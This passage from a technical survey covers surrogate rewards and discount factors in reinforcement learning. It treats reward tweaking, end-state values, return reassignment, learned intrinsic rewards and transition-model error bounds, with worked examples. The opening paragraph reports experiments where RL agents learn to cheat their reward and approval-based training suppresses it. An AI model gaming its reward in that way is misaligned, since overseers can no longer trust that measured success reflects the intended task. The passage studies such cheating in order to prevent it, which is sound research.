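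A practical system would probably have to learn its approval from examples. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this in the grid world. Approval was the difference between the predictions of two models, one for intended behaviour and one for cheating. In the data that Farquhar and colleagues released for neural-network agents, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time, while one-step training with exact approval gave the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath's best agent with learned approval never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low score to too little training, since the agent trained for 1,536 steps and the original experiment used about a million. An agent that seldom completes the task has had little opportunity to discover the cheat, so it isn't yet clear whether learned approval would prevent cheating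 in a fully trained agent.

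## Learning a surrogate from trajectories

Tessler and Mannor learn the surrogate from the agent's own trajectories, so they don't need a value estimate from a source such as old records or an overseer. Adding up the original rewards of two finished trajectories shows which was better, whatever discount factor the agent trains with. Their method, reward tweaking, searches for a reward function whose discounted sums rank the trajectories in the same order.

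### The reward-tweaking algorithm

The agent and the surrogate learn in parallel, in a repeating cycle:

1. The agent plays an episode, and the program stores its states and original rewards.
2. The program picks a batch of stored trajectories, cuts each at a random step and adds up the original rewards from that step on.
3. The program adjusts a neural network that computes r̃, so that pieces with higher totals get higher discounted sums of r̃.
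4. The agent trains on r̃ at its usual discount factor. It never sees the original reward.

The third step uses a logistic loss. For a pair of pieces, let A be the discounted surrogate sum of the one with the higher original total, and B that of the other. The loss is

−log[ e^A / (e^A + e^B) ] = log(1 + e^(B − A)),

which falls as A pulls ahead of B. The formula that Tessler and Mannor print is only the fraction in brackets. That fraction rises with A, so minimising it would teach r̃ to rank trajectories backwards. In the two-path task at γ = 0.2, the original reward gives A = 0.4 for right and B = 0.6 for left, and the fraction is 0.45. Adding the bonus of 1 for the first step right raises the fraction to 0.69, while the loss with the negative logarithm falls from 0.80 to 0.37. They describe the problem as logistic regression, so the missing logarithm is probably a misprint.

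A single update can be enough here. If each step of each path has its own surrogate reward, starting at the original value, one gradient step of size 1 changes the rewards to −0.05 and 0.39 on the left and 0.55 and 2.11 on the right. The discounted sums are then 0.03 and 0.97, so the agent goes right. The first-step rewards change five times as much as the second-step rewards because the discount multiplies the second-step rewards by 0.2.

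The loss uses only the order of the totals, so a total of 200 against 1 counts the same as 2 against 1. It also does not fix the scale of r̃. Once the order is right, multiplying every surrogate reward by 10 reduces the loss further, from 0.37 to 0.0003 in the example with the bonus. The surrogate rewards can therefore keep growing unless training stops or the designer penalises large ones.

### What convergence requires

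Tessler and Mannor argue informally that the algorithm reaches an optimal policy in the limit. The inverse-discount construction shows that a suitable reward exists, and the program will find it if the agent sees every trajectory infinitely often. The policy must therefore give every trajectory a positive probability, because the program can't compare going left with going right if the agent has only ever gone left. A task with two actions and 100 steps has about 10³⁰ action sequences, so in practice the method depends on the network generalising from a tiny sample.

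The argument also has a gap, because the loss compares pieces that start at different steps, but the inverse-discount reward is only certain to rank pieces correctly when they start at the same step. In the two-path task at γ = 0.2, this reward gives a discounted sum of 2.5 for the last step on the left and 2 for the whole path on the right, although the original totals are 0.5 and 2. The hand-made bonus happens to rank all these pieces correctly, but the existence theorem doesn't guarantee that every task has a reward that does so. Comparing only pieces that start at the same step would close the gap.

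The surrogate may have to change over time, so the network needs time as an input. Tessler and Mannor add the fraction of the episode remaining, (T − t)/T, to the state.

On long episodes, they save computation by using pieces of at most 100 steps. They relabel the time in each piece as if the episode ended where the piece ends, which is reasonable for Hopper because time can run out in any state. But the network then trains only on states with 100 steps or fewer remaining, and has to extrapolate to the other 900 time steps. No comparison includes rewards more than 100 steps apart, so the surrogate learns from 100-step totals. They found 100 steps sufficient and expected longer pieces to work better but take more time.

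### The puddle grid and Hopper

The puddle grid described earlier doesn't test this algorithm, because Tessler and Mannor computed the grid's surrogate reward from the optimal values instead of learning it from trajectories.

The Hopper experiment uses a learned surrogate reward. It compares TD3 on the original reward with TD3 on the surrogate at eight discount factors, with five seeds for each setting. Scores are undiscounted totals averaged over the seeds, with standard deviations after the ± sign.

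| γ | Original reward | Best run | Learned surrogate | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 414 ± 63 | 541 | 801 ± 510 | 1,754 |
| 0.95 | 523 ± 66 | 612 | 970 ± 253 | 1,140 |
| 0.97 | 678 ± 6 | 874 | 2,266 ± 730 | 3,071 |
| 0.98 | 1,912 ± 654 | 2,755 | 2,996 ± 617 | 3,572 |
| 0.985 | 2,656 ± 369 | 3,015 | 3,097 ± 454 | 3,622 |
| 0.99 | 3,190 ± 246 | 3,536 | 3,405 ± 141 | 3,579 |
| 0.995 | 3,120 ± 106 | 3,215 | 3,161 ± 73 | 3,228 |
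| 1 | 1,474 ± 608 | 2,682 | 1,331 ± 31 | 1,771 |

The surrogate helps most at intermediate discount factors. It more than triples the average at γ = 0.97 and nearly doubles it at 0.9, but the seeds at 0.9 vary so much that the second result could easily be luck. Tessler and Mannor observe that a good reward is harder to learn when the horizon is short.

At γ = 0.99, where the original reward does best, the gain is 215 points. This comparison matters most to a designer who can tune γ, but it is weak evidence because the gain is only about 1.5 times its standard error. The printed standard deviations of 6 at γ = 0.97 and 31 at γ = 1 also can't be right. The best of five runs can be at most two standard deviations above their average, but here it is 196 points above at γ = 0.97 and 440 points above at γ = 1.

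The surrogate doesn't remove the instability at high γ. With γ = 1, the average is slightly lower with the surrogate than with the original reward. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this instability as common in deep reinforcement learning.

Reward tweaking needs no extra experience but much more computation. Every four steps, the program evaluates r̃ along 256 trajectory segments of up to 100 steps each, for a total of up to 25,600 states. Tessler and Mannor recommend the method when a low γ greatly hurts performance or when experience is hard to collect.

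### Changing the value of the end state

Yin and colleagues first try a much smaller change, altering only the reward at the end of the episode. Programs normally give the end state a value of zero. If it has a value V instead, a run that ends after L steps gains γ^L · V in discounted return. The original total used to judge the agent stays the same. In their cycle example, a value of 2/γ makes ending worth −1 + γ, so the agent no longer prefers cycling, which is worth −1.

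The effect is clearest when every step pays the same reward c. A run of L steps then has a discounted return of

c/(1 − γ) + γ^L · [V − c/(1 − γ)].

If c is positive, longer runs have higher totals, and their discounted returns are higher exactly when V is below c/(1 − γ). If c is negative, shorter runs are better, and V must be above c/(1 − γ). On the correct side of this threshold, the discounted agent ranks all runs as their totals do. On the wrong side the ranking is fully reversed, and at the threshold all runs tie. (For negative c, the last inequality in the printed theorem points the wrong way.)

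Zero is on the correct side of the threshold in both cases, so this theorem is more useful for ruling out bad end values than for improving on zero. Yin and colleagues tested end values on either side of the threshold in CartPole, where the agent earns 1 for each step it keeps a pole balanced. At γ = 0.99, the threshold is 100. With an end value of zero, the policy-gradient algorithm A2C learned to balance the pole for the maximum of 500 steps, but with 100.1 it let the pole fall within ten.

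The theorem covers only deterministic tasks. Suppose each step gives a reward of 1 and the agent chooses between a run of 10 steps and a coin flip between 1 and 25 steps. The coin flip has the higher expected total reward, 13, but at γ = 0.9 the agent prefers the 10 steps for every V below the threshold.

When rewards vary, the guarantees are weaker. In a task with n states where the agent can avoid the end forever, define

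D = (largest reward − smallest reward) / (δ · γ^(n−1) · (1 − γ)),

where δ is the smallest positive probability, under any policy, of reaching the end within n − 1 steps. If all rewards are positive, an end value below −D makes the discounted agent's best policy optimal for the total. But every policy that avoids the end forever has an infinite total, so the theorem doesn't help choose among them. If all rewards are negative, an end value above D guarantees only that the agent's policy isn't the worst one.

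Following that advice can even make the agent fail a task it already solved. Suppose the agent can end the episode in one step for −5 or in three steps for −1 each, or wait at the start for −1 per step. At γ = 0.9 and with an end value of zero, the agent correctly takes the three-step route, which has a discounted return of −2.71. D is about 54.9. With an end value of 55, the discounted return is 37.4 for the three-step route and 44.5 for the one-step route, so the agent takes the one-step route and gets a total reward of −5 instead of −3 in the original task.

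An end value V also can't help when the competing runs are equally long. In the two-path task, both paths take two steps, so any V adds the same amount to each.

### Reassigning discounted returns

The second method of Yin and colleagues changes the rewards throughout each stored trajectory. The program sorts the trajectories by their original totals, sorts their discounted returns separately, and gives the lowest return to the trajectory with the lowest total, the next lowest to the next, and so on. It then spreads the difference evenly over the trajectory's L rewards by adding

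(new return − old return) · (1 − γ) / (1 − γ^L)

to each of them. In the two-path task at γ = 0.2, left and right simply swap returns.

| Path | Total | Old return | New return | Added to each reward | New rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.167 | 0.333, 0.333 |
| Right | 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.167 | 0.167, 2.167 |

The printed algorithm uses γ^(L−1) where the sum requires γ^L, which would give returns of 0.36 and 0.64 here. The error is negligible for long trajectories, but the formula divides by zero when a trajectory has only one step.

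Trajectories with very different totals can be sorted correctly and still have almost the same discounted return. To prevent this, the program makes the return rise by at least a fixed amount per unit of total, except at the lowest totals. This minimum slope was 0.3 for one lunar-landing task and 0.1 for the other tasks in the main comparison. A new trajectory gets its return by interpolation between stored trajectories with similar totals.

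The resulting rewards aren't a function of the state, because the same step can receive different additions in a good trajectory and a bad one. An algorithm that learns from individual steps averages these rewards, so the values it learns may not match the returns that the program assigned.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on two versions of the landing task and on the simulated robots Hopper and Walker2D, using DQN (which learns action values), soft actor-critic and TD3. They trained on the original rewards for 500,000 updates, then switched to the adjusted ones for another 500,000, while the baselines kept the original rewards. They ran each setting with five seeds. At γ = 0.97, the switch improved performance in every environment, and on the landing tasks it brought results close to those at γ = 0.99. On Hopper, it also helped at γ = 0.99.

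Yin and colleagues then extended the episodes to 8,000 steps on Walker2D and Humanoid. The adjusted rewards with γ = 0.99 beat the original rewards with either γ = 0.99 or γ = 0.999. At 0.999, discounted returns often exceeded 1,000, which they think is too large for the networks to fit well. If so, the improvement may come partly from scale, since their method changes the scale of the returns as well as the order, and they had no baseline that changed only the scale. They also chose different minimum slopes for different algorithms and robots in this test, and the slope can affect results considerably. On the continuous landing task at γ = 0.97, soft actor-critic averaged 218 with a slope of 0.1 and 119 with 0.4.

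### When luck decides the total

Reward tweaking and return reassignment both rank trajectories, which isn't the same as ranking policies when outcomes are partly random. Learning from pairs of trajectories can make the two rankings disagree systematically.

Suppose going left always gives a reward of 1 immediately, while going right gives nothing at first and then 10 with probability 0.2. Right has the higher expected total, 2 against 1, but its total is lower than left's in four out of five comparisons. If the states don't show whether the agent received the 10, r̃ must give every trip to the right the same score. The logistic loss is then smallest when left scores higher than right by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The trained agent therefore goes left, and more data makes this more certain.

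Reassigning returns fails here for a different reason. At γ = 0.2, trajectories with total rewards of 0, 1 and 10 have discounted returns of 0, 1 and 2. These are already in the right order, so sorting them changes nothing, and right's average return stays at 0.4, well below left's 1. The minimum slope would have to exceed 0.44 to correct the choice.

### Learning a reward by its effect on the agent

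An alternative is to judge a reward by how the agent behaves after training on it. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) treats the agent's reward as a design parameter, chosen by how well the resulting agent serves the designer's objective. That objective can be undiscounted total reward, and a low γ can be one of the agent's limits.

Sorg and colleagues' first experiment limited how far the agent could plan. The agent searched for worms in a small grid with three corridors, where it might need to look eight steps ahead to see one. The designer's objective was the number of worms eaten. The agent's reward combined eating with a bonus for actions it hadn't taken recently, and a simulation-based search chose the weights separately for each planning depth. The best combination did at least as well as the original reward at every depth, and sometimes matched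 the original reward with two more steps of planning. It gave no benefit at depth 0, where the agent acted at random, or from depth 8 upwards, where the agent could already see everything it needed. They conjecture that an agent without limits never gains from a changed reward.

Searching by simulation is slow. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) developed a method that improves the reward gradually from the agent's experience. A gradient is useful only if the agent's behaviour changes smoothly with its reward. In the two-path task at γ = 0.2, a perfectly trained agent gets a total of 1 when the bonus for going right is below 0.2, and a total of 2 when it is above, so a small change in the bonus has no effect on the total at almost every value. An agent that chooses actions at random, with probabilities that shift as it learns, avoids this problem.

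*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) used such an agent. The program updates the policy on the original reward plus a learned one. It then computes how a small change in the learned reward would have changed that update, and how the resulting change in the policy would have changed its score on the original reward. Multiplying the two effects gives the direction in which to change the learned reward.

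The learned bonus depends on whether the program discounts the score. Suppose the two-path agent starts with even odds and a bonus of zero. If the score is the undiscounted total, raising the bonus improves the score, since right is worth 1 more than left. If the score is discounted at γ = 0.2, right is worth 0.2 less than left, so the program makes the bonus negative and reinforces the agent's mistaken preference for left. Zheng and colleagues discounted both the agent's returns and the score at 0.99. As Tessler and Mannor point out, this method therefore improves learning on the discounted task. It would need an undiscounted score to produce a surrogate for total reward.

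Agents with the learned reward beat the A2C baseline on all 15 Atari games tested, and by more than 10% on nine of them. The comparison favours the method because Zheng and colleagues tried 24 combinations of settings per game and plotted the best, while the baseline kept its defaults. They also tested the method on five simulated robots that received rewards only every 20 steps, without tuning it for each robot. Performance improved on four robots and got worse on one. They then trained the robots on the learned reward alone, the way a surrogate would work. This did about as well as using both rewards on three robots, better on HalfCheetah and worse on Hopper.

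Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, came closer to the total-reward problem by learning the reward and the discount factor together. Their program maximises

the trained agent's score on the original reward − λ · γ,

where λ sets the size of a penalty on high discount factors. The penalty favours rewards that give useful feedback early enough for a short horizon to suffice. In the two-path task with the bonus of 1, the first rewards are 1 for right and 0.5 for left, so γ could fall to 0 without any loss. The paper defines the score as a discounted sum, but in the experiments Gupta and colleagues measured it without discounting and started the agent's γ at 0.99.

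The method analyzes the policy at the end of training rather than after a single update. The policy gradient is zero at convergence, and a small change in the reward shifts the policy parameters at which it is zero. Implicit differentiation gives the size of this shift without repeating the training, but it requires approximating the inverse of a very large matrix.

The experiments mostly tested whether the method could ignore a misleading bonus. In CartPole, where the best possible score is 500, Gupta and colleagues added a bonus for copying a poor policy. Adding the bonus directly to the original reward gave a score of 9, and their method gave 476. When the bonus was for copying a good policy, direct addition gave 499 and their method gave 487. The learned γ fell during training on the small tasks. On HalfCheetah, their only high-dimensional test, they kept γ fixed, so the results don't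 show whether learning γ and the reward together works on a robot. The experiments took 15 to 16 years of processor time in total.

Later work extends these two-level methods in several directions:

- *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* simplifies the update of Zheng and colleagues so that it works with any learning algorithm, not only policy gradients.
- *From Data to Rewards* (2025) learns rewards under which policy-gradient training produces the model that best fits a dataset, and tests this mainly on tabular data.
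- Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, train a separate optimiser to assemble reward functions from structured parts. Earlier evolutionary searches treated the reward as a black box.
- *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) analyses how much data such methods need when the inner agent maximises a discounted reward plus a bonus for randomness.

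In these methods, as in reward tweaking, the learned reward keeps changing while the agent trains on it. According to Bahrpeyma, how the speed of that change relates to the stability of learning is an unresolved problem.

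## Errors in the transition model and later changes to the task

A designer builds a surrogate for one task, but the agent may plan with transition probabilities estimated from limited data, or the task may change afterward. Tessler and Mannor argue that a surrogate helps with the first problem because model errors build up over fewer steps when the agent's γ is low. Their bounds support this for the agent's surrogate value, but much less for the original total reward.

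### How transition errors build up

Their argument adapts the simulation lemma of Kearns and Singh, which bounds the difference between a policy's value in an estimated model and its value in the real task. According to *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024), the lemma was first used to study exploration.

For each state and action, the model's error is the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true probabilities of every next state. The transition error ε is the largest such sum in the task. For example, if an action leads to two states with probability 0.5 each and the model estimates 0.6 and 0.4, the sum is 0.2.

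In that example the model moves a probability of 0.1, half the sum, from one state to the other. One step's error therefore changes the expected value of the next state by at most εC/2, where C is the gap between the highest and lowest possible values. Later steps have errors of the same kind, discounted by γ. If E is the largest error in a policy's value, then

E ≤ γεC/2 + γE, which gives E ≤ γεC / (2(1 − γ)).

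For an episode of T steps with surrogate rewards between 0 and R̃max, C is at most R̃max(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). Substituting this gives Tessler and Mannor's Proposition 2:

error in a policy's surrogate value ≤ γ(1 − γ^T) · R̃max · ε / (2(1 − γ)²).

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the error in values caused by an inaccurate transition model can grow with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the size of the values and the other from the number of steps over which errors build up. The survey also notes that errors in the reward do less damage. An error of δ in every reward changes a value by at most δ/(1 − γ).

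For γ = 0.9 and T = 100, the bound is 45 · R̃max · ε. The table takes the largest original reward as 1.

| Objective | Largest reward | Bound on the value error |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward, discounted | 1 | 45ε |
| Value-added surrogate | 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 11 | 495ε |
| Inverse-discount surrogate | 1/0.9¹⁰⁰, about 37,600 | about 1.7 million ε |
| Original reward, undiscounted | 1 | about 5,000ε |

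In the last row, values can differ by up to 100, so each of 100 steps can add 50ε.

The figure for the inverse-discount surrogate is much too pessimistic because the formula allows for the largest reward on every step. That surrogate's discounted sum equals the original total on every run, whatever model produced the run. Its value error therefore equals the undiscounted value error, so the bound of 5,000ε applies to it too.

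The formula also assumes that no surrogate reward is negative. The advantage reward is never above zero, so using its maximum as R̃max would give a bound of zero even for a badly wrong model. For this reward, the gap between the largest and smallest values has to replace R̃max.

In their proof, Tessler and Mannor describe the gain in robustness as a factor of 1/(1 − γ). The value-added bound in the table is about ten times lower than the undiscounted one, which matches this factor only because T is 100. At γ = 0.99, the same formula gives about 6,300ε, which is higher than the undiscounted bound.

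All of these bounds quickly become uninformative as ε grows. True surrogate values under the value-added reward lie between 0 and 100, so the bound of 495ε is of little use once ε exceeds 0.2. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* derives a bound that is tight, including its constants, and grows sublinearly with ε.

### From surrogate value to the original total

Proposition 2 compares the surrogate value of one fixed policy in two models, but the designer wants to know how much original reward the agent loses by choosing the policy that looks best in the estimated model.

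Jiang and colleagues prove that the chosen policy's loss is at most twice the largest value error of any policy. The factor of two arises because the model might overestimate the value of the chosen policy and underestimate that of the best one. For the value-added surrogate, the bound is 990ε.

That loss is measured in surrogate value, which discounts late mistakes heavily. With ε = 0.001, the guarantee allows a loss of 0.99. A mistake at step 30 that loses 23 units of original reward lowers the surrogate value at the start by 0.9³⁰ × 23, or about 0.98.

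The bound holds from every state, not just the first. If the agent's surrogate loss is at most D from every state, its loss of original reward over the episode is at most D · [1 + (1 − γ)T]. Here D is 990ε and the bracketed factor is 11, so the limit is about 10,900ε. For an agent that plans without a discount, the limit is 2 × 5,000ε = 10,000ε. At γ = 0.9, the proposition therefore gives no better guarantee for the original total than undiscounted planning does.

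The guarantee improves at lower γ. The same steps give about 2,050ε at γ = 0.2 and exactly zero at γ = 0, where the agent ignores its transition model and takes the action with the highest surrogate reward. It can't go wrong because Tessler and Mannor treat r̃ as exactly known while the transitions are uncertain.

### When V* depends on the same uncertain transitions

If the designer computes V* from the estimated model, the resulting estimate can be wrong by up to 5,000ε, the undiscounted bound. Any error in a value estimate can change the agent's surrogate values by up to the same amount, so the guarantee is no better than without a discount.

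Suppose the agent has to choose between two machines that give a reward of 1 on every step they run. The first runs for exactly 70 steps. The second runs for all 100 steps, but the estimated model gives it a 1% chance of breaking down after each step, a transition error of 0.02.

| Planning in the estimated model | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| No discount | 70 | 63.4 |
| Value-added reward at γ = 0.9, true V* | 70 | 92.5 |
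| Value-added reward at γ = 0.9, V* from the estimated model | 70 | 63.4 |

The discounted agent underrates the second machine by only 7.5 when the designer uses the true V*, and it correctly chooses that machine. If V* comes from the estimated model instead, the agent makes exactly the same mistake as the undiscounted planner, because the value-added reward makes the agent's optimal values equal to whatever V* the designer used, as long as the agent plans in the model that V* was computed from.

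The surrogate makes planning more robust to errors in the transition model only if V* comes from something more accurate than that model, such as a good simulator. Tessler and Mannor's Hopper experiment doesn't test this, because TD3 learns from recorded steps without estimating a transition model.

### Uncertainty near the end of the episode

An agent usually starts each episode in similar states and so has more data about them than about states it reaches late. Tessler and Mannor use this observation to motivate Proposition 3. It assumes that all transition errors lie in states the agent can reach only in the last L steps, and that the model is exact everywhere else. The bound is then

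γ^(T−L) · γ(1 − γ^L) · R̃max · ε / (2(1 − γ)²).

For T = 100, L = 10 and γ = 0.9, the value-added bound falls from 495ε to about 0.025ε, mostly because γ⁹⁰ is less than 0.0001.

The assumption that states are separated by time is easy to meet if the state includes a clock. Without one, a robot can be in the same posture early and late in an episode, and the proposition doesn't apply. The assumption of no early errors is harder to justify. More data about the early states reduces their errors but doesn't remove them, and a small early error could easily outweigh the late ones in the bound.

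The tiny number also applies only to the surrogate value at the start. Once the agent reaches the last ten steps, the uncertain model can mislead it as much as in any ten-step task, and the resulting mistakes count in full toward the original total.

The inverse-discount surrogate increases late rewards by almost exactly the factor that γ^(T−L) removes. Under the same assumptions, its bound is about 84ε, while applying the undiscounted argument to ten uncertain steps gives 50ε. Late uncertainty therefore gives this surrogate no advantage over undiscounted planning.

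### When the rewards or transitions change

The true task can also change after the designer has built the surrogate. Suppose the final reward of 2 on the right path of the two-path task is removed. Left now has the higher true total, 1 against 0. The old value-added rewards for γ = 0.2 still give discounted sums of 1 for left and 2 for right, so the agent goes right and earns a true total of 0.

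A program might instead record the current rewards and add only the stored part of the surrogate to them. The discounted sums at γ = 0.2 are then:

| Training reward | Left | Right | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current reward alone | 0.6 | 0 | Left |
| Value-added, with the old V* | 1 | 1.6 | Right |
| Bonus of 1 for the first step right | 0.6 | 1 | Right |
| Inverse-discount | 1 | 0 | Left |
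| Potential-based shaping, with the old V* as potential | −1.4 | −2 | Left |

The value-added reward and the bonus both still encode where the high reward used to be. The inverse-discount formula tracks only the time step, so it adapts to the change immediately. In this case, an agent with no surrogate would also have done better than one with the outdated value-added reward.

A change in the transitions can be less harmful, depending on how the program computes the added value. Suppose the reward of 2 is still there, but after the change, going right reaches it only 30% of the time and otherwise ends the episode. Going right then has an expected total reward of 0.6. If the program bases the added value on the old V* of the state the agent actually reaches, going right has a surrogate value of 0.3 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, and the agent correctly goes left. If the program instead adds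 a fixed 1.6 for the action, computed from the old probabilities, going right has a surrogate value of 1.72, and the agent goes right. Using the state actually reached corrects only for changes in the next step. If something changes further on, the stored V* of the next state is also wrong.

Potential-based shaping avoids this weakness because the shaping term contains no transition probabilities. Under the theorem's conditions, the discounted agent's optimal policies are those of the current reward in the current task, no matter how outdated Φ is.

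Some reward changes other than shaping and scaling also preserve the ranking of policies under any transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example where only one action in one state earns a reward, which is 1 if the agent stays in that state and 0.5 if it moves to another. Swapping the two numbers is one such change. Whatever the transition probabilities, a policy's value is proportional to how often, after discounting, it takes the rewarded action, both before and after the swap, so the ranking stays the same.

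### When the discount factor changes

Reusing a finished surrogate, as Tessler and Mannor suggest, is safe if the task and γ stay the same. But designers often adjust γ between runs, and Amit and colleagues mention large training projects that raise γ during a single run.

For example, an agent may have to choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 0 now followed by 0.8. The value-added reward for γ = 0.2 gives 1 for the first option. For the second, it gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and then 0.8. At γ = 0.2, the second option is worth 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.8, which equals its undiscounted total. But at γ = 0.9 it is worth 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.36, so the agent prefers it to the immediate 1. The surrogate already includes 80% of the future reward in the first step, and the agent now counts another 90% of it.

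Lowering γ causes the opposite error. In the two-path task, the value-added reward for γ = 0.9 gives 0.55 then 0.5 on the left path, and 0.2 then 2 on the right. An agent with γ = 0.2 values the left path at 0.65 and the right at 0.6, so it goes left.

The advantage reward avoids both problems. In the first example, it is 0 for taking 1 now and −0.2 for waiting, and it is 0 on the second step, so the agent chooses correctly at any γ. In the general formula for surrogates, Ψ is zero and there is no future value to cancel. The inverse-discount reward is much more sensitive to a change in γ. If it is built for γ = 0.2 and used at γ = 0.9, the delayed 0.8 becomes 4 and is discounted to 3.6, which is more than the immediate 1, so the agent wrongly waits.

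Shaping is also specific to one discount factor. If the shaping term uses a discount factor of 0.9 but the agent uses 0.2, the reward contains an extra 0.7Φ(s′).

### Inferring a reward under the wrong assumptions

Skalse and Abate study a related problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program tries to infer a person's reward from their behaviour. The program has to assume a discount factor, transition probabilities and a model of how the person chooses actions. In the usual models, the person acts optimally, makes worse choices with lower probability, or balances reward against randomness.

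Skalse and Abate (2023) prove that, under all three models, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true one if the discount factor or the transition probabilities are wrong. The result for discounting excludes tasks where actions never affect the next state. Skalse and Abate suppose that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to nearly correct policies, but leave the question open.

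In a later, less reassuring analysis, Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount or the transition model is wrong, however slightly, it is impossible to guarantee that the inferred reward is within a distance of 0.5 of the true one. On their scale, the distance between two rewards is 0 when they rank all policies alike and 1 when their rankings are exactly opposite.

Suppose that in the two-path task the person's discount factor is 0.9 but the program assumes 0.91. Shaping with a discount of 0.91 doesn't change behaviour if the discount factor is 0.91, so the program can't distinguish the true reward from one shaped with a potential of 200 after going left. At the person's actual discount factor of 0.9, this shaping adds 0.91 × 200 − 0.9 × 200 = 2 to the value of going left. Left is then worth 2.95 and right 1.8, so the program could return a reward that makes the wrong path optimal. S′-redistribution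 can cause the same problem when the assumed transition model is wrong.

A potential of 200 is extreme when the true rewards are at most 2, and these theorems concern the worst case over all possible rewards. Skalse and Abate note that the negative results may not hold if the program knows more about the reward, for example that only one transition earns anything. The discount can still affect which policies are optimal in that case, although they explain the exception by saying it doesn't. If a quick route reaches the rewarded transition half the time and a slower route always reaches it but takes nine steps longer, an agent with γ = 0.9 takes the quick route and one with γ = 0.99 takes the slower one.

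The theorems are about inference, but the ambiguity also matters for surrogates. Adding shaping at the agent's own γ to a perfect surrogate gives another perfect surrogate, so a designer who sees an agent behave perfectly at one γ can't tell whether the same reward will work at another.

### Low discounts as protection against overfitting

A low γ may help an agent with limited data even if no surrogate corrects it. Jiang and colleagues explain this as protection against overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the data. Their agent plans in an estimated model with discount factor γ, and they judge it in the true task with a higher factor γ_eval. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss is at most

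Rmax · (γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + 2Rmax / (1 − γ)² · √( log(2kN/δ) / (2n) ).

Here Rmax is the largest reward, k is the number of state-action pairs, n is the number of samples for each pair, and N is the number of policies that would be optimal at γ for at least one set of transition probabilities. The first term is the loss from planning over a shorter horizon, and it falls as γ rises. The second is the loss from errors in the model, and it grows with γ. When γ_eval is 1, as in a total-reward task, the first term is infinite.

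A larger N means that errors in the estimated transitions can lead the agent to more wrong policies. When γ = 0, transitions don't affect the agent's choice, so N is 1 if each state has a single action with the highest reward. N never falls as γ rises, and in a typical task with ten states and two actions it eventually reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 random tasks of that size with γ_eval = 0.99, using 1,000 datasets of each size per task. The best planning discount averaged between about 0.4 and 0.65 and rose as the agent got more data. Choosing γ by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data held back from planning, came close to the best fixed γ at every dataset size.

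The argument about N doesn't apply to the value-added reward, although this exact surrogate removes the harm from short-sightedness while keeping γ low. The argument requires a reward that doesn't vary with the transitions, and the value-added reward does vary with them because V* does. Jiang and colleagues note that without this requirement, every policy could be optimal at every γ. In the two-path task at γ = 0, an agent with the original reward goes left regardless of the data about later steps, but with a value-added reward estimated from the same data, it can go either way.

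Amit and colleagues found similar benefits from a low γ in agents that don't estimate a model. They trained TD3 on simulated robots for at most 200,000 steps, with 20 seeds per setting, and scored the policies on undiscounted reward. With 200,000 steps, a γ of about 0.99 worked best, and with fewer steps lower values generally did better. They also tried keeping γ at 0.999 and penalising large weights in the value network instead. This helped less than a low γ in some tasks and more in others, especially with little data, so lowering γ isn't the only way to control overfitting.

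Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, question whether a low γ protects against model errors where protection is most needed. They prove that, for a task that runs forever with a true discount below 1, planning with a lower γ gives the same optimal policy as keeping the true discount and altering the model. In the altered model, the agent has a fixed chance at each step of jumping to a random state, drawn from the same distribution whatever its current state and action. The jump adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it affects the choice only by reducing the influence of the real transitions, as a lower γ does.

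Planning with a lower discount factor is equivalent to adding imaginary observations to the data, in proportion to the real ones. If the true discount is 0.99 and the agent plans with 0.9, an action with 1,000 real observations gets 100 imaginary ones, while an action with 10 gets one. A sensible correction would have the most effect where data are scarce. Rathnam and colleagues report that a low γ performs poorly when the data cover actions unevenly, and that adding the same number of imaginary observations for every action does better across their test environments. This is compatible with an earlier result from Amit and colleagues, who used a different approach and found that the penalty equivalent to a low γ is weakest in the states the agent visits least.

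None of these experiments used a surrogate reward. In Rathnam and colleagues' terms, though, a low γ replaces part of each action's future value with a constant shared by all actions. The value-added reward replaces that part with an estimate of the value of the state the action leads to. This adds information that the agent's data lack if the estimate comes from an independent source, but if it is computed from the same data, it brings back the errors that the low γ had suppressed.
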